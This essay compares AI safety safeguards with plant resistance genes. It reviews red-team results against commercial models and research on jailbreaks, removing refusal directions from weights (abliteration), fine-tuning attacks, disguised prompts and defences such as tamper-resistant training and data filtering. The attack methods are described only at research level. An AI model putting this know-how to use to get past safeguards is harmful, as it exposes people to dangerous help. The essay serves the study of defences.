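The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks companies' safeguards and tells the companies what weaknesses it finds. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking advice, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

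In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the institute's red team, reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The team still broke every system it tested. More capable models were not much harder to break, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the improvement to the work companies put into their safeguards.

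In June 2026, a single gap in Claude Fable 5's safeguards led Anthropic to suspend access for everyone. The US government had restricted the model three days after its release because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

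A month later, the research organisation FAR.AI published estimates of what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and estimates that a universal jailbreak of either would cost at least $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, and Grok failed in its weakest area for $24. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of layers, because the companies' safeguards differ in many other ways. It does show that some safeguards now cost attackers far more to defeat than others, though AISI's record suggests that none is unbreakable.

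## Can safety be made harder to remove from a model's weights?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out its filters, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights, which that person can also edit.

A trained refusal blocks access to knowledge that the model still has. A developer can try to make the refusal harder to remove, or try to limit the useful knowledge that removing it would expose. The table sorts the main defences by what they leave in the model.

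| Defence | What it changes | Is the dangerous knowledge still there? |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper alignment | How the model continues after a harmful start | Yes |
| Spread-out refusal | Which activations can produce a refusal | Yes |
| Tamper-resistant training | How the model reacts to later fine-tuning | Probably, but harder to recover |
| Data filtering | What the model learns in the first place | Mostly not |
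| Decoy answers | What the model writes once refusals are gone | Yes, mixed with false details |

### Recovering from a bad start

Since ordinary safety training mostly affects the opening of an answer, Qi and colleagues tried to extend its effect to later words. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama-2 chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. In half of the training cases the refusal came at the start, as usual, and in the rest it came after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained the model on harmless instructions, paired with the original model's answers, to preserve its other behaviour.

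The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers under different attacks, and after fine-tuning on two ordinary tasks.

| Test | Original model | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many answers sampled, worst one counted | 54.9% | 11.3% |
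| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 obedience examples | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning on conversation summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

Recovery training nearly eliminated the accidental damage to safety from harmless fine-tuning, and it made the model only slightly less useful. But after fine-tuning meant to remove its safeguards, the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

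Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ordinary safety training lowers a model's chance of starting a harmful answer to 2%, but the model still continues 90% of the harmful answers that an attacker starts for it. Recovery training, which teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer, lowers that 90% to 5%. But an attacker who fine-tunes the model on complete harmful answers trains it both to start and to continue them, and can raise both percentages.

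Qi and colleagues had no access to the data Meta used for Llama-2's safety training, so they could only add recovery examples to the finished model. Including them from the start might work better.

### Deciding before answering

*ShallowDefend* takes the opposite approach and uses the fact that a short opening determines the rest of the answer. The model first writes an assessment of what the user really wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. The researchers trained it on conversations that spread a harmful request over several messages. They knew in advance which conversations were harmful, so a simple rule could check each decision and reward the correct ones.

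Across five sets of such conversations, this training raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% in a Llama model and from 46.1% to 93.4% in a Qwen model. On the hardest set, which consisted of attacks written by people, the trained Llama model still gave harmful replies 41.5% of the time and the trained Qwen model 24.8%. Refusals on one set of harmless requests also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% in Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% in Qwen.

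The researchers then overwrote the models' decisions to see how this changed their replies. When they inserted "refuse", even untrained models gave safe replies. When they inserted "comply", the untrained models mostly gave harmful replies but the trained ones stayed much safer, so the training had affected the reply as well as the decision.

The results suggest that the design mostly moves the single point of attack that shallow alignment creates, though the researchers say it removes that point. When they trained a Llama model without the decision line, it did worse against the human-written attacks than the original model. When they inserted a refusal followed by the start of a harmful reply, the protection faded as the inserted text grew longer. In Qwen, the trained models did only slightly better than the untrained ones.

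Anyone running an open-weight model can insert text in this way. The researchers exclude that case and assume an attacker who controls only the user's messages, so their method is better suited to hosted models. They also replayed fixed attacks and did not test an adaptive attacker.

### Refusing without the refusal direction

If removing one direction stops a model from refusing, a developer can train the model to refuse without that direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) did this with three open models in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. During training on harmful requests, they repeatedly removed the refusal direction from the activations and rewarded the model for refusing anyway. They recalculated the direction every few steps because training kept changing it.

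The table gives the attack success rate after the team removed the direction from the finished models. The middle column shows control models, which had the same extra refusal training with the direction left in place.

| Model | Original | Extra refusal training | Training with the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
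| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The control shows that more refusal training alone is not enough, although it helped Gemma considerably. The new training also made the models more resistant to altered inputs. In Gemma, the success rate of optimised strings fell from 61.4% to 11.6%. Yu and colleagues had found that four types of input attack push activations away from the refusal direction in all three models, and that restoring the lost component made the attacks far less effective. Some strings still worked on the trained Llama model, often by steering it into another language or an informal dialect. The team had calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, which may explain why these strings still worked.

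In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on 4,289 longer refusals. ("Abliteration" is a common name for editing the refusal direction out of a model's weights.) They suspected that refusals are easy to remove because they are short and nearly identical, which concentrates them in one signal. Each new refusal included a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation.

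| Model | Ordinary refusals: before → after removal | Longer refusals: before → after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

These are refusal rates, so higher is better. Some of the apparent refusals may be nonsense, since 10.9% of the edited Llama model's responses were no longer coherent. Even if the judge counted all of those as refusals, about 82% of the model's responses would still be real refusals.

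Removing the direction also did more damage to these models than to ordinary ones. The Llama model's general knowledge score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, while the original's fell from 47.5% to 46.8%. This fits the idea that longer refusals share more of the model's internal mechanisms with other behaviour. It also means an attacker has to give up more capability to remove the refusal direction than with an ordinary model.

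The length of the refusals may not explain all of the improvement, because the main comparison is with the original models, not with models that had the same amount of extra training on short refusals. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, such training halved the attack success rate in Gemma.

### A broader comparison

A later comparison is much less favourable to training with the direction removed. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tested seven defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth supplies the start of a compliant answer. They recalculated the weight edits for each defended model, as a real attacker would.

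A model that writes gibberish gives no harmful answers, so Brugere and colleagues combined harm with usefulness in one score:

score = (1 − average harm) × (lowest of three quality measures) × (share of general knowledge kept)

The quality measures are the share of responses that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless requests the model doesn't refuse. With one defence, a Qwen model produced very little harmful output, but only 54% of its responses were coherent.

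Yu and colleagues' method scored below the undefended model on five of the eight models. One of the three exceptions was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the same size and family as one in the original study, so the method may work on some models but not others. Its settings may also need adjusting for each model. When Brugere and colleagues tuned the defences on the Qwen model, the best competitor to their own method improved from 0.46 to 0.76.

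Their method, INSEP, scored 0.86 on that model and had the highest average across all eight. It makes the refusal direction harder for an attacker to find. INSEP measures how well the activations for harmful and harmless requests separate along it:

d = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

If the averages are 6 and 2 and each variance is 1, *d* is 16/2, or 8. If training moves the averages to 4.2 and 3.8, *d* falls to 0.08, and the attacker can no longer learn much about refusal from the difference. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing harmful requests, so refusal has to depend on something that doesn't show up in the averages.

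On the Qwen model, average harm after basic removal of the direction was 0.05 with INSEP and 0.80 without a defence. An automated search for the most effective edit raised average harm to 0.17 with INSEP and 0.85 without a defence.

Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against fine-tuning or against an attacker who searches the defended model for any direction that stops refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found several such directions using this kind of search. INSEP therefore blocks the easiest way to turn off refusal, but the harmful knowledge is still in the model and other attacks may reach it.

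### Training against later fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained models to resist fine-tuning itself. Their method is called TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. It starts from a model that already has some safeguard. In each round, the training program simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps and measures how far the safeguard has weakened. It then adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The quantity it tries to minimise is

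λ₁ × (loss of protection after the simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability)

where the two λs set how much each part counts.

In the main experiment, the safeguard suppressed weapons-related knowledge in Llama 3 8B. The team measured this knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25%. They attacked the protected models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most lasting 500 steps. For comparison, the table includes RMU, an earlier method that suppresses knowledge by changing a model's internal representation of the subject.

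| Subject | Undefended | RMU, before → after attacks | TAR, before → after attacks | General knowledge, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

RMU suppressed the knowledge, but fine-tuning brought most of it back. TAR kept scores on that knowledge close to random guessing, but it lowered general knowledge scores by about 11 percentage points. Few developers would accept that loss in a model they want people to use.

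Averages can also hide successful attacks. The biosecurity average of about 35% is roughly what we would see if 22 of the 26 attacks recovered nothing and four recovered everything. Tamirisa and colleagues report that nearly all the attacks left scores close to random guessing. But protection was uneven against methods that train only a small set of added weights, and against some settings that differed from those in the simulated attacks.

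The team also used TAR to protect refusals, but it was much less effective at this than at keeping knowledge suppressed. After fine-tuning attacks, the protected model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model, and its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The comparison between the two experiments is rough because they used different attacks and amounts of training.

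### Why durability claims can reverse

A small change in the fine-tuning procedure can make a defence look strong or weak. Qi and colleagues found this when testing their other defence, which protects the first five tokens of an answer during fine-tuning. When the training steps started small and grew gradually, the model gave harmful answers 8.1% of the time after fine-tuning on obedience examples. Without the gradual start, the rate was 69.6%. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rate was 4.6% with the gradual start and 29.1% without it.

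A company that runs a fine-tuning service can require the safer procedure, but an attacker who has the weights will choose whichever procedure works best. Russinovich therefore argues that researchers must develop each attack afresh against the protected model and state exactly what the attacker can do. The same review cites work in which fine-tuning designed to preserve a model's abilities defeated tamper-resistant defences as a class.

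An attacker may not need to fine-tune a model to get past its safeguards. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simple, well-known methods raised attack success rates on safeguarded open-weight models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

That result is easier to understand if the suppressed knowledge is still in the weights. TAR makes one way of recovering the knowledge much harder, but that doesn't mean the model has lost it. Even if scores stay low after 26 attacks, another attack could succeed.

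### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering caused no measured loss of unrelated abilities, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. By comparison, most of the attacks on TAR lasted 500 steps, and fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove most refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

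These figures come from different models and tests, but a large gap makes sense. To restore refused answers, an attacker only has to stop the model from refusing, because it has already learned the subject. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, which takes much more data and is possible only if someone has that data. In this respect, filtering is like barley's *mlo* resistance, which works because the plant lacks something the fungus needs.

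O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example after a search tool had retrieved it. Filtering also doesn't help with requests that need no special knowledge, such as one for a threatening letter. And it has to happen before pre-training, so it can't protect a model that already exists.

A model may also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Li and colleagues tested this in an invented medical world, where they could control everything a small model learned. Some drugs in this world lowered blood pressure, for instance, and others caused heart failure. The researchers counted a statement that a drug causes heart failure as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but they counted an answer to someone asking how to cause heart failure as harmful.

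The team removed every text that went from a harmful outcome to the drug that causes it, but kept the warnings about side effects. The models could turn the warnings around. All of them refused direct requests after safety training, but attacks brought out harmful answers:

| Pre-training data | Harmful answers when the start was supplied | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
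|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Harmful texts rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | not reported here |
| All mention of harmful outcomes removed | near 0% | near 0% | 53.9% |
| Harmful texts removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

Removing all mention of harmful outcomes worked, but it also removed information the models needed to answer many safe questions. In real subjects, how much useful knowledge is lost would depend on how closely the dangerous and useful facts are connected. Dangerous facts are probably easier to infer in an invented world with simple two-way facts than in biology, where a dangerous procedure may take many steps that a model can't deduce from general knowledge.

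The safety verdicts in the last row are Li and colleagues' own addition. They inserted "safe" or "unsafe" after each passage of pre-training text, and a signal to stop after each "unsafe". The model learns to judge its own output at regular intervals and to stop when it judges the output unsafe. The team also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on real text this way. Those models resisted supplied openings, optimised strings and fine-tuning better than a model with ordinary pre-training and safety training.

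Although this happens during pre-training, the model can still produce the harmful answer and depends on its own verdict to stop. Someone running a private copy could ignore that verdict and make the model continue, which users of a hosted model can't do.

### Making the answers unreliable

Russinovich's defence, Fool's Gold, is designed on the assumption that the attacker will succeed in removing refusals, so it trains the model to give convincing but wrong answers afterwards. Training simulates the removal of the refusal direction and rewards the altered model for answers with a false critical detail, while keeping the unaltered model's refusals and harmless answers close to what they were.

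Russinovich tested whether a model can learn behaviour that appears only after the attack by training a Qwen model to write a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. Whether the phrase appeared before or after the attack depended on the state of the model during training. When the model was trained under the simulated attack, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of responses before a real attack and 99.98% after it. When the model was trained normally, the phrase appeared in 78.31% of responses before the attack and 0.14% after it.

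The full defence met its targets on seven of eight models. After refusals were removed, 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw. Without the defence, the same models also made serious mistakes, but the share of answers with a fatal flaw was 27 to 84 percentage points lower.

An attacker can ask the same question many times. If 80% of answers are flawed and the flaws are independent, five attempts will include at least one sound answer 67% of the time, but the attacker will have difficulty recognising it. In one Qwen model, combining the details that recurred across 64 answers produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test requests. A perfect checker would have raised this to 41.7%, and an attacker could extract considerably more from some other models.

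The defence has no effect when someone gets past the refusals by rewording a request, because rewording leaves the model in its normal state. It also fails if the original model, without decoys, is public, since an attacker can use that instead. Developers would therefore have to add the decoys before a model's first release.

Decoys also carry a danger that refusals don't. A procedure with one wrong quantity or temperature may fail harmlessly, or it may injure the person following it and people nearby. Russinovich has not found a way to make decoys fail safely, and considers the current checks on their content too weak for a real release.

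## How close is the parallel with gene-for-gene breakdown?

Getting a harmful request past a filter closely resembles the breakdown of a resistance gene. The attacker rewrites the text and leaves the filter alone, as a pathogen changes its own molecule while the plant's receptor stays the same. Editing or fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing is different, because it changes the defender. The table lists eight points of comparison.

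| Point | Resistance gene in a crop | AI safeguard | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes | The pathogen | The request, for filters; the model, for weight edits and fine-tuning | Close for filters only |
| Disguise | One fungal protein hides another | Style or wording hides what a request is about | Partial |
| Which attack works | Depends on the pairing of strain and variety | Depends mostly on the model | Weak |
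| Source of new attacks | Random mutation, then selection | Deliberate search | Weak |
| Spread | Reproduction over many generations | Copying | Weak |
| Repair | A new variety, usually after years | A quick patch for hosted models, none for released weights | Weak |
| Withdrawing the defence | The pathogen may become recognisable again | Known attacks stay known | None |
| Taking away what the attacker needs | *mlo* barley | Filtered training data | Partial |

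### Who changes?

The stem rust protein AvrSr35 is a clear example of a change on the pathogen's side. *Allelic variation of Avr genes in highly virulent strains* compares the version that the receptor Sr35 recognises with a version from a strain that escapes it. They differ in 40 single amino acids and two insertions or deletions, but only one difference lies where the protein touches the receptor. Exchanging that amino acid, with no change to the receptor, ended recognition of the first version and restored recognition of the second.

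The tests of the refusal direction followed the same logic, since removing it stopped refusals and adding it caused them. But Arditi and colleagues changed the defending model, while the rust researchers changed the attacker's molecule. The respellings that Roblox players used against the chat filter are a closer match for the rust, because there too the change was on the attacker's side.

Some pathogens do interfere with the defender. Many plant receptors only detect a pathogen and rely on separate helper receptors to kill the infected cell. In the tomato and potato family, a few helpers called NRCs serve many detectors. *Plant pathogens convergently evolved to counteract redundant nodes* (Derevnina, Contreras and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for pathogen proteins that disable this network. The team put 165 proteins from bacteria, nematodes, aphids and the potato blight organism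 into leaves of a tobacco relative, together with a resistance protein and its trigger. The triggered resistance protein normally kills the leaf tissue, but five of the pathogen proteins prevented this for one of the two resistance proteins tested.

The team then used altered helpers that kill cells without a pathogen present. One blight protein and one nematode protein still stopped the helpers NRC2 and NRC3 from killing cells, so they must act after recognition. Neither protein stopped a third helper, NRC4. The nematode protein binds to the helpers themselves, while the blight protein works through another plant protein that normally dampens them.

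This is a good parallel for a model that represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it, which Zhao and colleagues found with some jailbreaks. The closest match is the meaningless string that stopped a small Qwen model from refusing. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads, the parts of a model that draw information from earlier words, that contributed most to the refusal direction. When the string was added, these heads drew on it instead of the harmful request, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. Both the string and the blight protein came from outside and disrupted a defensive response without changing the model's weights or the plant's genes.

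Backup helpers can defeat this kind of interference. The resistance protein Rx, which protects against a potato virus, can use any of the three helpers. The blight and nematode proteins had no effect on Rx in ordinary plants, but when Derevnina and colleagues silenced NRC4, both proteins blocked the response and the virus spread. Unlike a pyramid of resistance genes, which duplicates recognition, these helpers duplicate the steps that follow it. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions, but these don't seem to provide the same backup, since removing just one often bypassed refusal.

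Editing refusals out of the weights is more like a plant losing its resistance gene. According to *Coexpression network analysis of the genes regulated by two types of resistance*, earlier studies suggest that a mutation in one receptor gene is enough to make a resistant plant susceptible to a given strain. Yet about 14% of all genes in thale cress, a common laboratory plant, may be directly related to defence. Losing one necessary part can therefore disable a defence that has many parts. Similarly, the finding that suppressing one neuron gets past most refusals doesn't show that the neuron produces refusals by itself.

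A plant can also lose a resistance gene by accident while breeders select for something else, much as a model can lose some refusals during fine-tuning on harmless data.

Deliberately removing a safeguard has no counterpart in farming. Someone who downloads a model and strips out its refusals is like the grower rather than the pathogen, because they control the model as a grower controls the crop. But a grower has good reason to keep a working resistance gene, whereas the person altering the model wants the safeguard gone, and other people may suffer the resulting harm.

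### A protein that hides another

Some disguises leave a request's harmful content in place but stop a safeguard from responding to it. Similarly, the stem canker fungus of oilseed rape has a protein, AvrLm4-7, that stops the resistance gene *Rlm3* from responding to another fungal protein, AvrLm3.

In experiments described by Petit-Houdenot and Fudal, silencing the gene for AvrLm4-7 in a strain that could infect *Rlm3* plants allowed the plants to recognise the strain, and adding the gene to a strain that *Rlm3* normally stops let that strain infect them. The fungus therefore escapes *Rlm3* while keeping AvrLm3, which all strains appear to retain and which probably helps them infect plants.

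How the masking works is unknown. Lazar, Mesarich and colleagues (2022), in *A new family of structurally conserved fungal effectors displays epistatic interactions*, report that AvrLm4-7 doesn't switch off the gene for AvrLm3, and that the two proteins don't seem to bind to each other. The proteins have similar three-dimensional shapes, though they share little of their amino acid sequence. When the team gave the canker fungus a similarly shaped protein from a tomato fungus, *Rlm3* plants recognised it, but AvrLm4-7 could mask it too.

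*Recent Findings Unravel Genes and Genetic Factors Underlying Leptosphaeria maculans Resistance* reports that AvrLm4-7 suppresses several of the plant's defence signals. It may therefore weaken the plant's defences in general, which would make it more like the blight protein than a disguise. But plants with *Rlm7* still recognise AvrLm4-7 and stop the fungus, so it can't disable their response completely. The effect is at least selective, as it is when a poem hides what a request is about from a model that still refuses the same request in prose.

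Breeders can exploit this selectivity. *Rlm7* can recognise strains that keep AvrLm4-7, and *Rlm3* can recognise strains that lose it, because the loss exposes AvrLm3. Petit-Houdenot and Fudal therefore suggest using the two resistance genes together, and propose a similar combination against a tomato wilt fungus. They are less sure whether to put both genes in one variety or alternate them, because planting them together could favour strains that escape both.

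A company could try the same thing by combining a filter that detects plain harmful requests with one that detects the disguise. This is harder with text because an attacker can switch from verse to a rare language or an encoding, whereas the fungus has only one known protein that hides AvrLm3. All of these disguises also have harmless uses, so blocking every poem would stop far more harmless requests than attacks.

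### Does the pairing decide which attack works?

Gene-for-gene theory makes the testable prediction that an attack's success depends on which strain meets which variety. A canker strain that has lost only *AvrLm1* can infect oilseed rape with *Rlm1* but not with *Rlm7*. The reverse is true of a strain that has lost only *AvrLm4-7*, so neither variety is better overall.

Plants also have more general resistance, which comes from many genes with small effects. Vasquez-Teuber and colleagues explain in *Breeding and management of major resistance genes to stem canker/blackleg* that this resistance is harder for pathogens to overcome. A variety with strong general resistance should do better than a weaker one against most strains.

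Arditi and colleagues compared seven attacks on models from two families, with each model's default system prompt in place. If AI safeguards follow the gene-for-gene pattern, the models' ranking by attack success rate should change from one attack to the next, but it should stay much the same if the models have something like general resistance. The table shows the success rates of the four attacks for which all six models have results.

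| Model | Refusal direction removed | String optimised across several models | Prompts written by people | Request rewritten by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 16.8% | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 13.0% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 48.4% | 28.4% | 58.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 46.0% | 31.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 54.5% |

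Every Qwen model did worse than every Llama model against every attack, including the three attacks not shown, which looks like general resistance. Within each family, though, the order depends on the attack. The largest Qwen model was the most vulnerable of the three to prompts written by people and the least vulnerable to the optimised string. Removing the refusal direction worked better on the smallest Llama model than on the 13-billion-parameter one, but rewriting worked better on the larger model.

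We can estimate how much the pairing matters by splitting the variation in success rates into differences between models, differences between attacks, and a remainder due to particular pairings of model and attack. In the oilseed rape example, if success is 100% when a strain escapes the variety's gene and 0% when it doesn't, both varieties and both strains average 50%, so all the variation comes from the pairing. For the five models with results for all seven attacks, differences between models account for 75% of the variation, differences between attacks for 18%, and the pairing for only about 8%.

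Even that 8% is partly due to chance. With 159 requests, two equally vulnerable models could easily differ by ten percentage points at middling success rates, and several of the changes in order are no larger than that. The sample is also narrow, since most of the variation between models is a difference between two model families.

Much of Llama's apparent general resistance may come from how it responds to its system prompt. Without that prompt, removing the refusal direction worked about as well on the smallest Llama model as on the Qwen models. The study doesn't report results for the other attacks without the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the two families would swap ranks under those attacks too.

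How researchers score answers can also change which attack looks strongest. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested eight attacks on three models and scored the answers in three ways. One attack succeeded 52.7% of the time under one method and 6.7% under another. The ranking of the attacks changed with the scoring method, but the ranking of the models did not. So the general difference between the Llama and Qwen models is probably more reliable than small differences between particular attacks.

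The pairing of attack and model still matters in newer systems. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the most successful type of attack differed among three Claude models, although overall success rates were only about 3% to 8%.

The best defence to add may also depend on the attack. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) introduces a defence and compares it with three others across many combinations of model and attack. The new defence did best in 73.4% of the combinations and one of the others in 23.5%. If defences were perfectly general, one of them should do best in almost every combination, though these percentages don't show how large the differences were. The new defence reduced the median harm score for one kind of disguised request from 9 to 2, but the score for an attack based on automated search was still 8.

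Xiao and colleagues' experiment with writing styles is closer to gene-for-gene specificity, because only safety examples in the matching style fully repaired all three models. Protection aimed at a particular weakness may therefore be quite specific to that weakness, even if a model's original safety training works more generally.

Resistance genes don't always follow the one-to-one pattern, as *Rlm1* and *LepR3* show. Vasquez-Teuber and colleagues report that *Rlm4*, *Rlm7* and *Rlm9* are versions of a single gene. *Dual recognition of structurally unrelated mildew effectors underlies the broad-spectrum resistance* describes a wheat gene, *Pm3e*, that recognises two structurally unrelated mildew proteins. *Pm3e* may still recognise a strain that alters only one of them, so even one resistance gene can be more than a single-feature safeguard.

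### Search and spread

Mutations happen whether or not they help a pathogen. When mildew overcame *Pm8*, most of the escape variants that Kunz and colleagues found had lost or damaged the matching fungal gene, as we would expect if random errors supply the changes and selection keeps the useful ones. Someone attacking a chat model, by contrast, chooses what to try next. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes attackers who send a request, read the reply and revise their approach. Some practise on a substitute model first.

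Feedback on partial progress can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. A lock with four dials and ten positions on each has 10,000 combinations, but if it clicks whenever one dial is right, a thief needs at most 40 tries. Selection can also reward partial progress, but only when the partial change helps the pathogen survive. The single changes in AvrLr15 that Cui and colleagues tested would not have helped leaf rust survive on *Lr15* wheat.

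The contrast is less sharp when an attacker keeps trying. In the test by Bayoumi and colleagues, seeing the model's replies helped the attacker only slightly. But even the attacker without feedback used a language model to write plausible attempts, whereas random changes to a sentence would mostly have produced nonsense.

A pathogen that can evade a resistance gene spreads that ability by reproducing. Sexual reproduction can speed this up by combining changes that arose in different strains. *Efficacy of Blackleg Major Resistance Genes in B. napus in Germany* reports roughly equal numbers of the two mating types among 562 samples of the canker fungus, a sign of regular sexual reproduction. The resulting spores start the first infections each season, which helps the fungus adapt quickly to new resistance genes.

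A jailbreak can spread much faster than an escaped strain because people can copy it. The first person to find one can publish it, and others can use it the same day or combine it with another method. The formula for how quickly an escaped strain takes over a field has no real counterpart here, because an attack doesn't have to outcompete older attacks and doesn't disappear when few people use it.

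Wide use of a safeguard still gives people more reason to attack it, much as wide planting of a resistance gene favours strains that escape it. Wang and colleagues found signs of this selection in 840 samples of rice blast from the southern United States. American growers had not used the resistance genes that match four of the fungus's genes, and those four varied little over almost six decades. Fungal genes that matched resistance genes in the fields changed much more.

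### Patches and recalls

Breeding a new resistance gene into a good variety usually takes years, but a company that hosts a model can change a filter for every user at once. Anthropic, for example, dealt with the jailbreak that led to restrictions on Claude Fable 5 within the same month.

A quick fix is possible but not guaranteed. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that one short phrase could override the operator's instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. Xu and colleagues also point out that a developer who relies on fine-tuning as a defence has to repeat it for each model.

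Plant scientists are finding faster ways to respond too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plant NLRs*, report that researchers have engineered some receptors to resist new pathogens. Petit-Houdenot and Fudal describe one way to do this in thale cress. The plant detects a bacterial enzyme because the enzyme cuts a particular plant protein. Researchers replaced the cutting site with sites that other pathogens' enzymes cut, and the same detection system then responded to those pathogens. This is closer to updating a filter than to searching wild plants for another gene, though farmers still have to plant the new varieties.

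The two cases differ most after a defence has failed, because a resistance gene that has stopped working may become useful again if growers stop using it for a time. Rice growers began using *Pi-ta* against blast in the late 1990s, and the matching fungal gene, *AVR-Pita1*, became less common over the next five years. After growers stopped using *Pi-ta*, *AVR-Pita1* became more common again, and 99% of recent samples carried it. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happened because strains without a working copy are less fit, although earlier laboratory tests did not find that strains missing such genes were less aggressive.

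Withdrawing an AI filter for a while would not make attackers forget how to get past it. An attack may stop working because the company changes the model or the filter, but a written copy of the attack doesn't decay. A farmer can sow a different wheat next season, whereas a developer can't change the copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. Those copies remain vulnerable, including to attacks invented years later.

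### Does filtered training data resemble *mlo*?

Barley with *mlo* lacks a protein the fungus needs, and a model trained on filtered data lacks knowledge the attacker wants. Neither defence relies on recognising the attacker, so an attacker can't defeat either one just by changing appearance.

Both *mlo* resistance and data filtering have held up well. De Silva and Fernando report that *mlo* works against almost all strains of powdery mildew, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood long fine-tuning on the subject removed from their training data. The evidence isn't equivalent, since the *mlo* record comes from farms across a continent and the filtering record from laboratory tests of fairly small models.

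Both defences also have side effects, and both are narrow. *Mlo* does not stop every barley disease, and removing texts about biological weapons does not stop a model from helping with fraud.

The main weakness in the comparison is that people can supply the model's missing knowledge in the prompt, while a mildew spore can't supply the barley protein missing from the leaf.

Another difference is that the barley lacks something the fungus uses to get in, while the filtered model lacks what the attacker wants. Some forms of resistance in rice are closer to the filtered model. De Silva and Fernando describe rice in which changes to the DNA beside the *SWEET* genes stop blight bacteria from switching on the plant's sugar supply. The bacteria can enter the leaf but get less food. The rice still contains sugar, however, so a bacterium with another way to release it could benefit. A model that never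 learned a procedure has nothing equivalent to release, unless it can work the procedure out from what it did learn.

Breeders have one practical advantage in that they can cross *mlo* into an existing barley variety, while a developer has to filter the data before training a model.

### Comparisons with immunity and computer security

AI researchers have more often compared safeguards with animal immunity. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) credits Forrest and colleagues' work on detecting network intrusions with pioneering the comparison between immunity and computer security. The paper divides biological immunity into four tiers and matches them to six layers of protection for AI agents, models that use other software to carry out tasks. The agents would create, test and share "vaccines" against new attacks.

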